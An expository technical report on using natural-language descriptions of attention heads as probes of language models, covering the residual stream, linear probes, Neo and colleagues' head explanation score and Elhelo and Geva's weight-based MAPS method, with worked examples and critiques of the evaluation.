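# Natural-language descriptions of attention heads as probes of a language model's intermediate layers

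## Attention heads, intermediate layers and what a probe is

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. A model has many heads, arranged in layers. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) studies models ranging from Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), to Llama-3.1 70B, which has 5,120 (80 layers of 64).

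An attention head acquires its function during training, which adjusts the numbers inside the head until the whole model predicts text well. Because no engineer chose that function, researchers have to work it out afterwards. They can describe it in a plain English sentence, such as "looks back from the word 'capital' to the name of a country and makes the name of its capital city more likely as the next word". A person can write such a description, but for thousands of heads researchers tend to use a language model. The subject model is the language model whose internals are being studied, and the describer is the language model that writes the description. The describer may be a copy of the subject model.

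A sentence like this works as a probe, or measuring instrument, if it implies a prediction that could turn out false, such as that the head will be active on one text and idle on another. Otherwise it is only a caption. The rest of this report is about how far such sentences measure what happens in a model's intermediate layers, the ones between the input and the final prediction, and when they only seem to.

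### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors have a fixed length, from hundreds of numbers in a small model up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer in turn processes these vectors, one for each position in the text.

A standard layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information between positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

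h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (sum of the outputs of the heads in layer ℓ) + (output of the MLP in layer ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector at one position after layer ℓ. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expands the equation to show that the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added up to that point. Their formula and the one here both omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real models. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

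Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. What one head writes stays in the stream until a later part of the model cancels it out. They also note that the stream has no preferred axes. One could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is no reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean anything by itself, so tools for reading the stream generally look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

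The vector that a layer, head or other unit produces on a particular input is its activation. A single head's activation is easily confused with the residual stream at some layer, which is the sum of the outputs of all the heads so far and other terms, including the original token vector. The sum alone does not show what each term contributed. Even a correct description of the stream at layer 20 as representing France leaves open which of several hundred heads added that information, or whether any did, since the original token vector may have contained it from the start. Most published work in which a language model describes its own internal vectors uses the residual stream, so its results are only indirect evidence about single heads.

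### Inside a head

Take a head at position t. It has access to the stream vectors x_1, …, x_t, at that position and all earlier ones, and it contains four matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another by multiplication. The matrix W_Q turns x_t into a query, and W_K turns each x_i into a key. Both are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The head multiplies query and key entry by entry and adds up the products (the dot product), which gives a score for each position i:

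s(t, i) = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_i) / √d

where d is the length of the query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

a(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σ_(j ≤ t) exp(s(t, j))

The attention pattern is the set of these weights over all pairs of positions. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head gives about two thirds of its weight to the position with the highest score.

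The material itself comes from the other two matrices. W_V turns each x_i into a value vector, the head averages the values according to the weights, and W_O turns the average into a vector of the stream's full length:

output(t) = W_O · Σ_(i ≤ t) a(t, i) W_V x_i

That output is the head's activation at position t, which the head adds to the stream. The notation follows *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), with the scaling by √d and the output matrix that Barez and colleagues include.

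Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices act only in pairs. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. What the head copies from there and writes depends on the product W_O W_V, the OV circuit. (Elhelo and Geva write this as W_VO because they multiply from the other side.) Elhage and colleagues justify the split with a thought experiment. If we run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, each head in the second run applies a fixed linear map to the vectors it reads.

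In the capital-city example, the QK circuit matches "capital" with country names, and the OV circuit turns the vector for France into one that favours "Paris". Another head could have the same QK circuit but copy "France" instead. A picture of the attention pattern shows only where a head attends, and a description limited to that would fit both heads.

The split also limits what a head can do, and so what a description can accurately say it does. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a model with a single attention layer that helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". The same head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because its OV circuit receives only "keep" and promotes both "mind" and "bay", whether the head is attending from "in" or "at". The natural description of this head, "completes idioms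 with *keep*", therefore overstates what it does.

Ablation is a common tool in work on heads and on the residual stream. It removes a unit's contribution on an input, most simply by setting its output to zero, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The change in the model's predictions shows how much they depended on that unit.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers call these directions features, and someone has to label each one after training, usually by looking at the texts on which it is active.

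### Linear probes

The standard tool for reading an intermediate layer is the probe, which predates all of the describers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a simple classifier to the vectors at each layer of image-classification networks and called these classifiers probes. They suggested thinking of probes as thermometers at many different locations. The comparison fits because a probe measures a network without influencing it.

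For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

where x is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. To build one, a researcher runs the subject model on texts with known labels (say, 1 if the text mentions a country and 0 if it does not) and saves the activation at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The subject model stays frozen throughout: only w and b change. For a property with more than two values, Alain and Bengio use a matrix of weights and a softmax. They add that the fitting problem is convex, which means that the search cannot get stuck at a solution that merely looks best from nearby.

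For example, an activation with only two numbers, x = (2, 1), and a probe with w = (0.5, −1) and b = 0.5 give a score of 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The probe's estimated probability that the property is present is sigmoid(0.5), or about 0.62. If the second number in x were 2, the score would be −0.5 and the probability about 0.38. Geometrically, w defines a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. The same formula works on the output of one head or on the residual stream, and a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret unless the report states which was used.

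The classifier is kept simple because a linear probe is meant to measure whether the network has put a property into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the input than the previous layer did. Yet the answer has to be easiest to read at the final layer. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it easy to read by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw data for the same lion. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph is useful to someone who has to decide quickly whether to run. A linear probe does not measure whether the model goes on to use the property.

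A probe can also detect only the concepts that its labels cover. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, see this reliance on a fixed set of concepts as the limitation that free-text descriptions are meant to overcome. If a model has formed a category that nobody thought to label, no probe will be trained to detect it, but a describer writing in free text could at least name it.

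### Two kinds of description

A head description is a text that generalises about what an attention head does across inputs. If the description is "maps a country to its capital", any input on which the head does something else counts against it.

An activation description is a text about one vector that a model produces on one input. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) formally defines the task as running a frozen model on a text, taking the last token's vector after a chosen layer, and recovering in natural language the information that the vector encodes. Whether the description is correct does not depend on what the model does on other inputs.

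The wording of a description doesn't reliably show whether it describes a head or a single activation. "Names of capital cities" could summarise a head's behaviour over a million texts or describe one vector. Getting from activation descriptions to a head description requires describing the head's output on many inputs and then generalising, and the generalisation can be wrong even if every individual description is correct. A head description gives only an expectation about the next activation, since the head may be inactive on that text or, if it has several behaviours, may be doing something else. A description of one sparse-autoencoder feature in a head's output applies across inputs, as a head description does, but covers only one part of what the head writes.

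### How a text can act as a probe

Descriptions are most commonly used for prediction. Researchers give a description and a new text to a person or a language model, ask at which tokens the unit will be active, and compare the guesses with the real activations. Feldhus and Kopf call this predictive simulation. It was developed around neurons, the single units inside an MLP, each of which has one number per token. A head has a row of attention weights and an output vector, so researchers must first choose what counts as its activity, such as the weight it puts on some kind of earlier token or the length of the vector it writes. Friedman and colleagues avoid this choice by splitting each head's output into sparse-autoencoder features, which are either active or inactive at a given token. Their standard example of a rule is "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", meaning that the feature that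 promotes "English" should be active at the word "speaks" when a Canadian city appears earlier in the text.

Once a description accurately predicts when a unit is active, the unit itself can be used to detect what the description names. If a head is active when, and only when, the text has named a Canadian city, its activity on a new text is evidence that such a name has appeared, and nobody has to train a classifier to find out. The head is a poor detector if it is also active on many occasions that the description leaves out.

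A description can also replace part of the head's computation if it is written as a program or a set of rules exact enough to run. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces attention heads with programs and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text, using heads set to zero as one baseline. A description that runs must specify more than one that is only read, because it has to return an answer on every input. For example, a program for "attends to the most recent noun" must also produce attention weights for a text with no nouns.

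*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaces a head's attention weights partway through training with a fixed table of numbers, a cruder substitute than a description. The head no longer needs queries and keys, but it keeps its value and output matrices. The vectors it averages still vary with the text, so its output does too. A description that stands in for only the attention pattern replaces the same part of the head, the QK circuit, and leaves the OV circuit in place. If the model then performs as well as before, that supports the account of where the head attends but does not test any account of what the head writes.

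The remaining use is translation, in which a describer called a verbalizer takes an activation as input and returns text. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) contrasts this approach with predicting labels chosen in advance and with searching for individual features. Language models normally take tokens as input, so a verbalizer needs another way to receive an activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses an adapter, a component that converts the activation into a few artificial token vectors, which the describer then processes like word vectors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a design that feeds the activation into a complete copy of the subject model at the point where a word's vector would normally enter. That design adds a reconstructor, a model that turns the text back into an activation. The text is scored by how close the rebuilt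 activation is to the original. This requires no human labels, but it does not check whether any claim in the text is true.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) groups linear probes with verbalizers because both describe a residual-stream state, whether with a label, a token or a sentence. On this view, a linear probe is a describer with a tiny vocabulary. The labels that define this vocabulary also provide correct answers for checking the probe's output, but a free-form sentence about a vector has no such reference answer.

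## Describing a head from the text that activates it

One way to describe a unit inside a model is to collect texts that activate it and ask a describer what they have in common. Researchers can then test the description by using it to predict the unit's activity on new texts. They first developed this method for neurons, and the main attempt to apply it to whole attention heads reuses most of its steps.

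### The method for neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used GPT-4, a much larger model, as both explainer and simulator. The explainer received excerpts of text with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. The simulator received only that explanation and some text, and predicted the activation at each token. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), the explainer used the five excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, and the simulator predicted activations on five to ten new excerpts.

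The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, a simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10 and 2 scores 0.98, and one that predicts 10, 0, 0 and 0 scores −0.33. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions half as large would score the same.

Bills and colleagues also devised a more demanding test, the ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out as

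ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the subject model's next-token probabilities when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations. D(mean) is the average change when the neuron's mean activation replaces the real activations instead. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. Because this score takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

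OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its team's explanations scored badly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower for later layers and for larger subject models.

Neurons may be hard to explain partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in layer 10 had an average explanation score of 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random text. When they searched the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718. But the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so the second figure does not apply to a typical direction.

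OpenAI also listed limits that would remain even if explanations scored highly. Such explanations describe a correlation between the neuron's activation and the input text, which may not hold for other kinds of text. They also leave out how the neuron affects the rest of the model. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be helping the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the same explanation would fit both.

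### From a neuron to a head

Unlike a neuron, a head has no single number per token that measures its activity. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) obtained one by measuring how strongly a head's output activates one particular neuron. They mainly studied GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and used GPT-4 to write the descriptions.

They began with the neurons. A next-token neuron is an MLP neuron whose output pushes the model towards one particular token. To find such neurons, Neo and colleagues computed

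s = max over tokens t of (w_out · e_t)

where w_out is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream when it is active, and e_t is the model's vector for token t. A high s means that the neuron writes almost directly in favour of one token. They took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers, 200 in all.

Next they ran 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a large mixed collection of prose and code, and for each neuron kept the 20 that activated it most strongly. They cut words from the start of each prompt as long as the neuron's activation stayed at 80% or more of its original level, and discarded prompts still longer than 100 tokens. This reduced a whole news article about a baseball team in Oakland to "while baseball stadiums can come and", where the next word is "go".

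For each prompt they then calculated a head attribution score for every head:

A = h · e

Here h is the head's output vector and e is the list of the neuron's input weights, which determine what the neuron responds to in the stream. The dot product is large when the head writes something that activates the neuron. Heads in layers after the neuron get a score of zero because they cannot affect it. Neo and colleagues call a head active on a prompt if its score is at least two standard deviations above the mean.

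That threshold depends on how the other heads score on the same prompt. If the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the threshold is 1.0, and a head that scores 1.1 counts as active. On another prompt with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.6, the threshold is 1.4, and the same score counts as inactive. A head's label can therefore change because other heads behaved differently, and no description of that head alone could predict this.

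Neo and colleagues kept only heads that were active on 5 to 15 of a neuron's 20 prompts (25% to 75%). This gives GPT-4 both active and inactive texts to compare. It also excludes any head that drives the neuron on every prompt, so the sample consists of heads that seem to depend on context.

One example is a head that activates a neuron for the word "as". GPT-4 received lists of active prompts, including "could begin as early as" and "The lead would reach as high as", and inactive ones, including "a video game console such as" and "whatever he wants so long as". It was told that the head helps to predict "as" and asked what distinguishes the active prompts. GPT-4 answered that they contain phrases about an approximate time, a possible range, or a comparison with some speed or level.

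To test a description, Neo and colleagues repeated the search on a separate part of The Pile and took ten new prompts that strongly activate the neuron. They gave GPT-4 the description and one new prompt at a time, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the head would be active. They took the correct answers from the dot products. For the "as" neuron, the new prompts in the paper's walkthrough end in "as many as", "as little as", "as well as" and "such as". A cruder description, "active at the second 'as' in 'as … as'", would predict activity on "as well as", while GPT-4's description in terms of ranges would not. New prompts can therefore distinguish between descriptions that fit the original examples equally well.

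New prompts can also be too similar to the old ones. A description of a head linked to the word "only" quotes several phrases that activated it, including "for informational purposes only", and one test prompt ends in "for illustrative purposes only". GPT-4 could get this prompt right by matching words, without any general idea of what the head responds to.

### What the descriptions leave out

Each description covers a pair of one head and one neuron, so "active in phrases about a range" means that the head helps to activate the "as" neuron in such phrases. The head may write something else in texts where that neuron is inactive. Neo and colleagues also found two heads that activate the same "number" neuron in different contexts, one in rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and the other in identifiers, as in "passport number". They left the reverse case, in which one head activates several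 neurons, to future work.

GPT-4 also receives no attention patterns, only the text and a label, so its description covers the context in which the head affects the neuron. The description does not identify which earlier word the head attends to (determined by the QK circuit) or separate that from what the head copies (determined by the OV circuit). For "as early as", the test would give the same result whether the head attended to "early", the first "as" or some other word.

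One class of heads is especially hard to describe from the text that activates it. Neo and colleagues found heads that are active only when a phrase is being repeated, as in "How many minutes are there between 4:18 PM … How many minutes are there". These heads behave like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and promote whatever came next. Given such prompts, GPT-4 attributed the head's activity to "a more complex context or multiple ideas and events" rather than to the repetition.

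The method fails here because each active prompt repeats a different phrase, so the prompts share no words or subject for GPT-4 to notice. The shortening step may also mislead GPT-4. Active prompts tend to be longer than inactive ones, probably because cutting the first occurrence of the phrase would lower the neuron's activation, and GPT-4 sometimes gave length as the explanation. This is a serious gap in a method for describing heads, since matching earlier text to later text is one of the main things attention makes possible.

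### The head explanation score

Neo and colleagues grade each description with what they call the head explanation score. Four counts go into it:

- TP (true positives): GPT-4 answers "active" and the head is active.
- FP (false positives): GPT-4 answers "active" and the head is inactive.
- TN (true negatives): GPT-4 answers "inactive" and the head is inactive.
- FN (false negatives): GPT-4 answers "inactive" and the head is active.

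The paper's text defines the score as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of active prompts that GPT-4 identifies, TP / (TP + FN), and the true negative rate is the share of inactive prompts that it identifies, TN / (TN + FP). The printed formula is different:

E = ½ × [TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN)]

These fractions are precision, the share of "active" answers that are correct, and negative predictive value, the share of "inactive" answers that are correct. The preprint by Neo and colleagues and the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2024 use the same formula.

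The choice of denominators can change the score considerably. Suppose a head is active on one of the ten test prompts and its description is too broad. GPT-4 identifies the active prompt but also answers "active" on four others, so TP is 1, FP is 4, TN is 5 and FN is 0. The printed formula gives ½ × (1/5 + 5/5) = 0.60, while averaging the two rates gives ½ × (1/1 + 5/9) = 0.78. If the description is instead too narrow, and GPT-4 misses four of five active prompts but raises no false alarms, the printed formula gives 0.78 and the rates give 0.60.

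A rule for special cases suggests that Neo and colleagues computed the score with the formula as printed. If GPT-4 gives the same answer on every prompt, one of the fractions may be undefined, and the other becomes the whole score. This can happen with the printed formula because TP + FP is zero when every answer is "inactive". With the two rates, a fraction is undefined only if the ten prompts are all active or all inactive, and Neo and colleagues removed those cases.

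Under this rule, if a head is inactive on eight of the ten prompts and GPT-4 always answers "inactive", the score is 0.8, although the answers contain no information about when the head is active. Averaging the accuracy on active prompts with the accuracy on inactive prompts would give 0.5.

Coin-flip guesses score about 0.5 under either version. In the printed version, the expected precision of random answers is the share of prompts on which the head is active, and the expected negative predictive value is the share on which it is inactive. These shares add up to 1, so their average is 0.5. But GPT-4 may not guess evenly, and if most heads are inactive on most test prompts and GPT-4 leans towards "inactive", worthless descriptions could average more than 0.5.

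### How well the descriptions predict

The mean score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575. Neo and colleagues tried giving 10, 20 or 30 prompts per neuron to GPT-4, which produced mean scores of 0.571, 0.575 and 0.565, and settled on 20. They also ran the procedure on smaller models and on randomly chosen neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large.

| Subject model and neurons | Mean head explanation score |
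|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, next-token neurons | 0.650 |
| GPT-2 Medium, next-token neurons | 0.610 |
| GPT-2 Large, next-token neurons | 0.575 |
| GPT-2 Large, random neurons | 0.558 |
| Pythia 160M, next-token neurons | 0.621 |
| Pythia 1.4B, next-token neurons | 0.574 |

The gap between next-token neurons and random neurons in GPT-2 Large is 0.017. Neo and colleagues report that the two sets of scores differ significantly (p = 3.2 × 10⁻¹²) on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, but a very small p-value does not mean the gap is large. The p-value may also overstate the evidence, because heads linked to the same neuron share the same ten test prompts, so their scores are not independent. The higher means for the smaller models are even harder to judge because the only random baseline comes from GPT-2 Large.

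GPT-4 also wrote and used descriptions in the random-neuron baseline, so the comparison measures only whether next-token neurons are a better choice than other neurons. Measuring what the descriptions contribute would require giving GPT-4 no description, or the description of a different head, and seeing how far the score falls.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show why such a control is needed. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations of how those classifiers work. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. The predictors still scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a task description and the class names, which means they agreed with at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, and explanations added little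 to their scores.

The parallel with heads is imperfect because "surgeon" means something to a language model before it reads any explanation, whereas "active" does not. GPT-4 therefore has less information to use when it has no description. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanations merely named the class behind each label and contained nothing about how the classifier works. A head description could similarly score well by listing phrases from the active prompts.

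The size of the test is another problem, at least for judging single heads. With a 50% chance of being right on each of ten prompts, the probability of getting seven or more right is

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.17

The numbers 120, 45, 10 and 1 count the ways to get exactly seven, eight, nine and ten right. Among 1,000 heads with worthless descriptions, about 170 would therefore score at least seven out of ten, and about 55 would score at least eight. With 100 prompts, guessing would produce 70 or more correct answers only about four times in 100,000.

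The head explanation score can be even less stable than the number of correct answers. Suppose GPT-4 answers "active" once, correctly, and "inactive" nine times, seven of them correctly. The score is 0.89, but it would be 0.39 if the one "active" answer had been wrong. The average over many heads is steadier, but a high score picked from the top of the list is weak evidence that the description of that head is accurate.

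### The ablation test

Neo and colleagues also set individual heads to zero and measured how much the probability of the neuron's token fell. It fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was inactive. The difference was significant in all three GPT-2 models, with p-values from about 10⁻⁵ for Small to 10⁻²³ for Large.

This result supports the dot product as a measure of activity, since a head that scores high on it does help to predict the token, at least on average. It supports the written descriptions much less, because the dot products seem to have determined which prompts counted as active. If so, the result would have been the same whatever GPT-4 had written. A direct test would sort new prompts by GPT-4's predictions and check whether ablation hurts token prediction more where the description predicts activity.

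The changes in probability were also small compared with the original values. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may be active in the same contexts, or that backup heads take over when a head is removed. Either would make a head look less important under ablation than it normally is.

### Later work

Few studies have followed up this work directly. Feldhus and Kopf's October 2025 survey lists only two projects that describe attention heads in words, one by Neo and colleagues and another by Elhelo and Geva that starts from a head's weights. No later study seems to have scored plain-English descriptions of whole heads on held-out text at a larger scale, so there is no newer figure to compare with 0.575.

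Most progress on predicting activity from descriptions has been on sparse-autoencoder features. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) uses language-model agents that revise their explanations over several rounds. This improved prediction accuracy by 7.7% over existing methods on features that are hard to interpret. Revision might also help with Neo and colleagues' repeated-phrase heads, because a describer that can test its own guesses could rule out prompt length as an explanation. Nobody appears to have tried this. Friedman and colleagues, whose rules cover features within a head's output, test each rule on about 100 held-out text openings, ten times as many as Neo and colleagues use for a head.

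Heads are harder to describe for several reasons. In 2026, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, released HeadVis, a tool for forming and testing hypotheses about heads. They point out that a head combines two circuits, is active across a whole context, and can behave quite differently on broad text than on a specific dataset. Neo and colleagues had hoped to reduce this last problem by using a varied collection of text, and each of their prompt sets drew on at least two parts of The Pile. But the selection was still narrow, because every prompt strongly activated a chosen neuron.

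*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* raises a different objection, that natural-language descriptions cannot replace a unit in the model's computation. The ablation score avoids this problem for neurons because a simulator can turn the description into numbers that replace the activations. A simulator for a head would have to produce a full row of attention weights or an output vector at every position, which is much more than a yes-or-no answer about one neuron.

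*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) also gives some evidence about how much of a head a short description could cover. It compares each head's attention with twelve fixed operations, such as attending to the previous token, after setting aside attention to sinks, which are positions that receive weight when a head has nothing useful to read. For the median head, the best-matching operation accounts for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. A free-text description could do better than a list of twelve operations, and these figures concern only where heads attend. Still, they are consistent with the modest scores for GPT-2 and make it likely that a description that is right about one neuron omits most of what the head does.

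## Describing a head from its weights

Neo and colleagues could describe only what a head did in the prompts they had collected. A head's weights don't change with the text, and they determine what the head would write for any input. Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), therefore uses only the weights, without collecting texts or running the subject model. MAPS can score every head for an operation chosen in advance, such as mapping a country to its capital. It can also start from a single head and have a language model describe whatever operation stands out. Nearly all the evidence that MAPS works concerns the scores rather than the descriptions.

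### Turning a head into a table of token pairs

The embedding matrix E has one row for each token in the vocabulary, containing the vector with which that token enters the residual stream. At the other end of the model, the unembedding matrix U turns a stream vector into a score for every token. Elhelo and Geva put a head's OV circuit between the two:

M = E W_VO U

Suppose a head gives all its attention to a position that contains e_s, the embedding of token s. The head then writes e_s W_VO to the stream. Multiplying this output by U shows how much it would raise or lower each token's score if it went straight to the end of the model. M therefore has a row for every token the head might read and a column for every token it might promote. In a head that maps countries to capitals, "Paris" should have one of the highest scores in the row for "France". A head that copies words should have high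 scores on the diagonal, where the row and column tokens match.

Researchers call this kind of reading vocabulary projection. The formula comes from Elhage and colleagues. Others had used it mostly to confirm what a particular head did in a circuit they had already found, before Elhelo and Geva applied it to every head in six models.

By the second layer, the residual stream at a token's position contains the first MLP's output as well as the original embedding. For five of the six models, Elhelo and Geva therefore passed the embeddings through that MLP before multiplying by W_VO, except for heads in the first layer, which come before the MLP. For Llama-3.1 70B, they got better results without this step.

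M is much too large to read in full. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which gives 2.5 billion scores per head, and Llama-3.1's has about 130,000, which gives about 17 billion. Any description has to rely on a small selection of rows and columns.

### Scoring a head for a known relation

One way to select them is to begin with a list of token pairs that share a relation, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). The relation score is the share of pairs for which the head strongly promotes the right target:

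φ = (number of pairs (s, t) with t among the k highest scores in row s) / (number of pairs)

Here is an invented head with four countries and a vocabulary of only six possible targets:

| Token read | Paris | Cairo | Santiago | Sofia | French | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Egypt | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Chile | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Bulgaria | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

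With k = 2, France counts because its top two targets are "Paris" and "French". Egypt counts because "Cairo" comes second, and Bulgaria counts because "Sofia" comes first. Chile does not count because "Santiago" comes third, behind "the" and "Paris". The relation score is 3/4 = 0.75. With k = 1, it would be 0.5, because Egypt's top target is "Paris" and Egypt would no longer count. With k = 3, it would be 1, because Chile would also count.

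Elhelo and Geva assembled pairs for 20 relations, including "word to first letter", "adjective to comparative" and "English to Spanish". They set k to 10 for most relations and to 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary has more ways of writing the same word. They used a k of 1 or 3 for copying because they wanted a stricter test. To find heads that suppress a target, they reversed the signs in M and calculated the same score.

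Elhelo and Geva class a head as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. This is a low threshold for "implements". The Pythia models have 32 usable country–capital pairs, so a head needs to place the right capital in its top ten for only five countries. But random matrices rarely reach the threshold. When they replaced the heads with random matrices with similar means and spreads, no matrix passed in five of the models, and 5 of 1,200 passed in GPT-2 XL, compared with 250 of the real heads.

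### Testing the scores on a running model

A relation score predicts what a head will output, so Elhelo and Geva compared it with heads' actual outputs. They gave the model short prompts such as "This is a document about England", took each head's output at the last position and multiplied it by U. They used the share of pairs for which the correct target appeared in the top k as a second relation score, measured on real activations, and calculated the correlation between the two scores across heads.

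They did this in two ways: with the head's attention restricted to the word itself, and with normal attention. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Relation | Attention restricted to the word | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Job to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |

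The restricted version is the easier test because it forces the head to read only one token, which is the assumption behind M. The result then depends mainly on whether that token's vector in a middle layer still resembles its embedding, and for most relations it does. Normal attention also involves the QK circuit, and for "word to last letter" the correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.36. Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads switch operation depending on the context.

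One head in GPT-2 Small has a score of 0.88 for copying names, based on its weights. On "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promotes the right name in only 23% of cases, but this rises to 92% when the prompt first gives two examples of a name being repeated. The weights correctly show that the head can copy names, but not when it will.

Some correlations may also be low partly because the scores vary too little to predict. For example, no head in Llama-3.1 8B scores above 0.10 for "job to workplace" (as in "chef" to "kitchen"). Low scores can't be the full explanation, because the highest score for "word to homophone" is just 0.08 and its correlation is 0.85 with restricted attention. High correlations also need some caution, because a few heads with high scores can produce a strong correlation even when many others score near zero. Only five heads in this model pass the threshold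 for "country to capital".

Both scores in this comparison use U to turn a head's output into tokens, so a strong correlation does not show that later layers use the output in that way. Elhelo and Geva tested this by ablating the highest-scoring heads. They set those heads' outputs to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads.

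| Subject model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, word to first letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 12B, object to category | 75 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
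| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first row shows the paper's clearest result. Without the 75 heads that MAPS ranks highest, Pythia 12B gets no capitals right, while its average accuracy on two unrelated tasks stays at about 0.9. As a group, these heads are therefore necessary for naming capitals.

The result does not show what any one of the 75 removed heads does. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the 15% threshold for this relation, so more than half of those removed scored too low to count as implementing it. The unrelated tasks also had to rely on mostly different heads, so heads that help with facts about countries in general could pass this test as specialists in capitals.

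The Llama-3.1 results are weaker. In the 70B model, removing 154 heads for "noun to pronoun" had no effect on accuracy. The model may still reach the answer through its MLPs or lower-scoring heads, or MAPS may have picked the wrong heads. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

As a further check, MAPS was compared with earlier work on GPT-2 Small, which had identified three heads that copy names and two that suppress them. MAPS classified all five correctly. It also found 21 more name-copying heads, six of which the earlier work had labelled as backup heads. The original five all scored above the threshold for other relations too.

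### From the table to a sentence

A list of relations covers only the operations that someone thought to include, and a linear probe's labels have the same weakness. Describing a head without such a list requires first finding the important parts of M.

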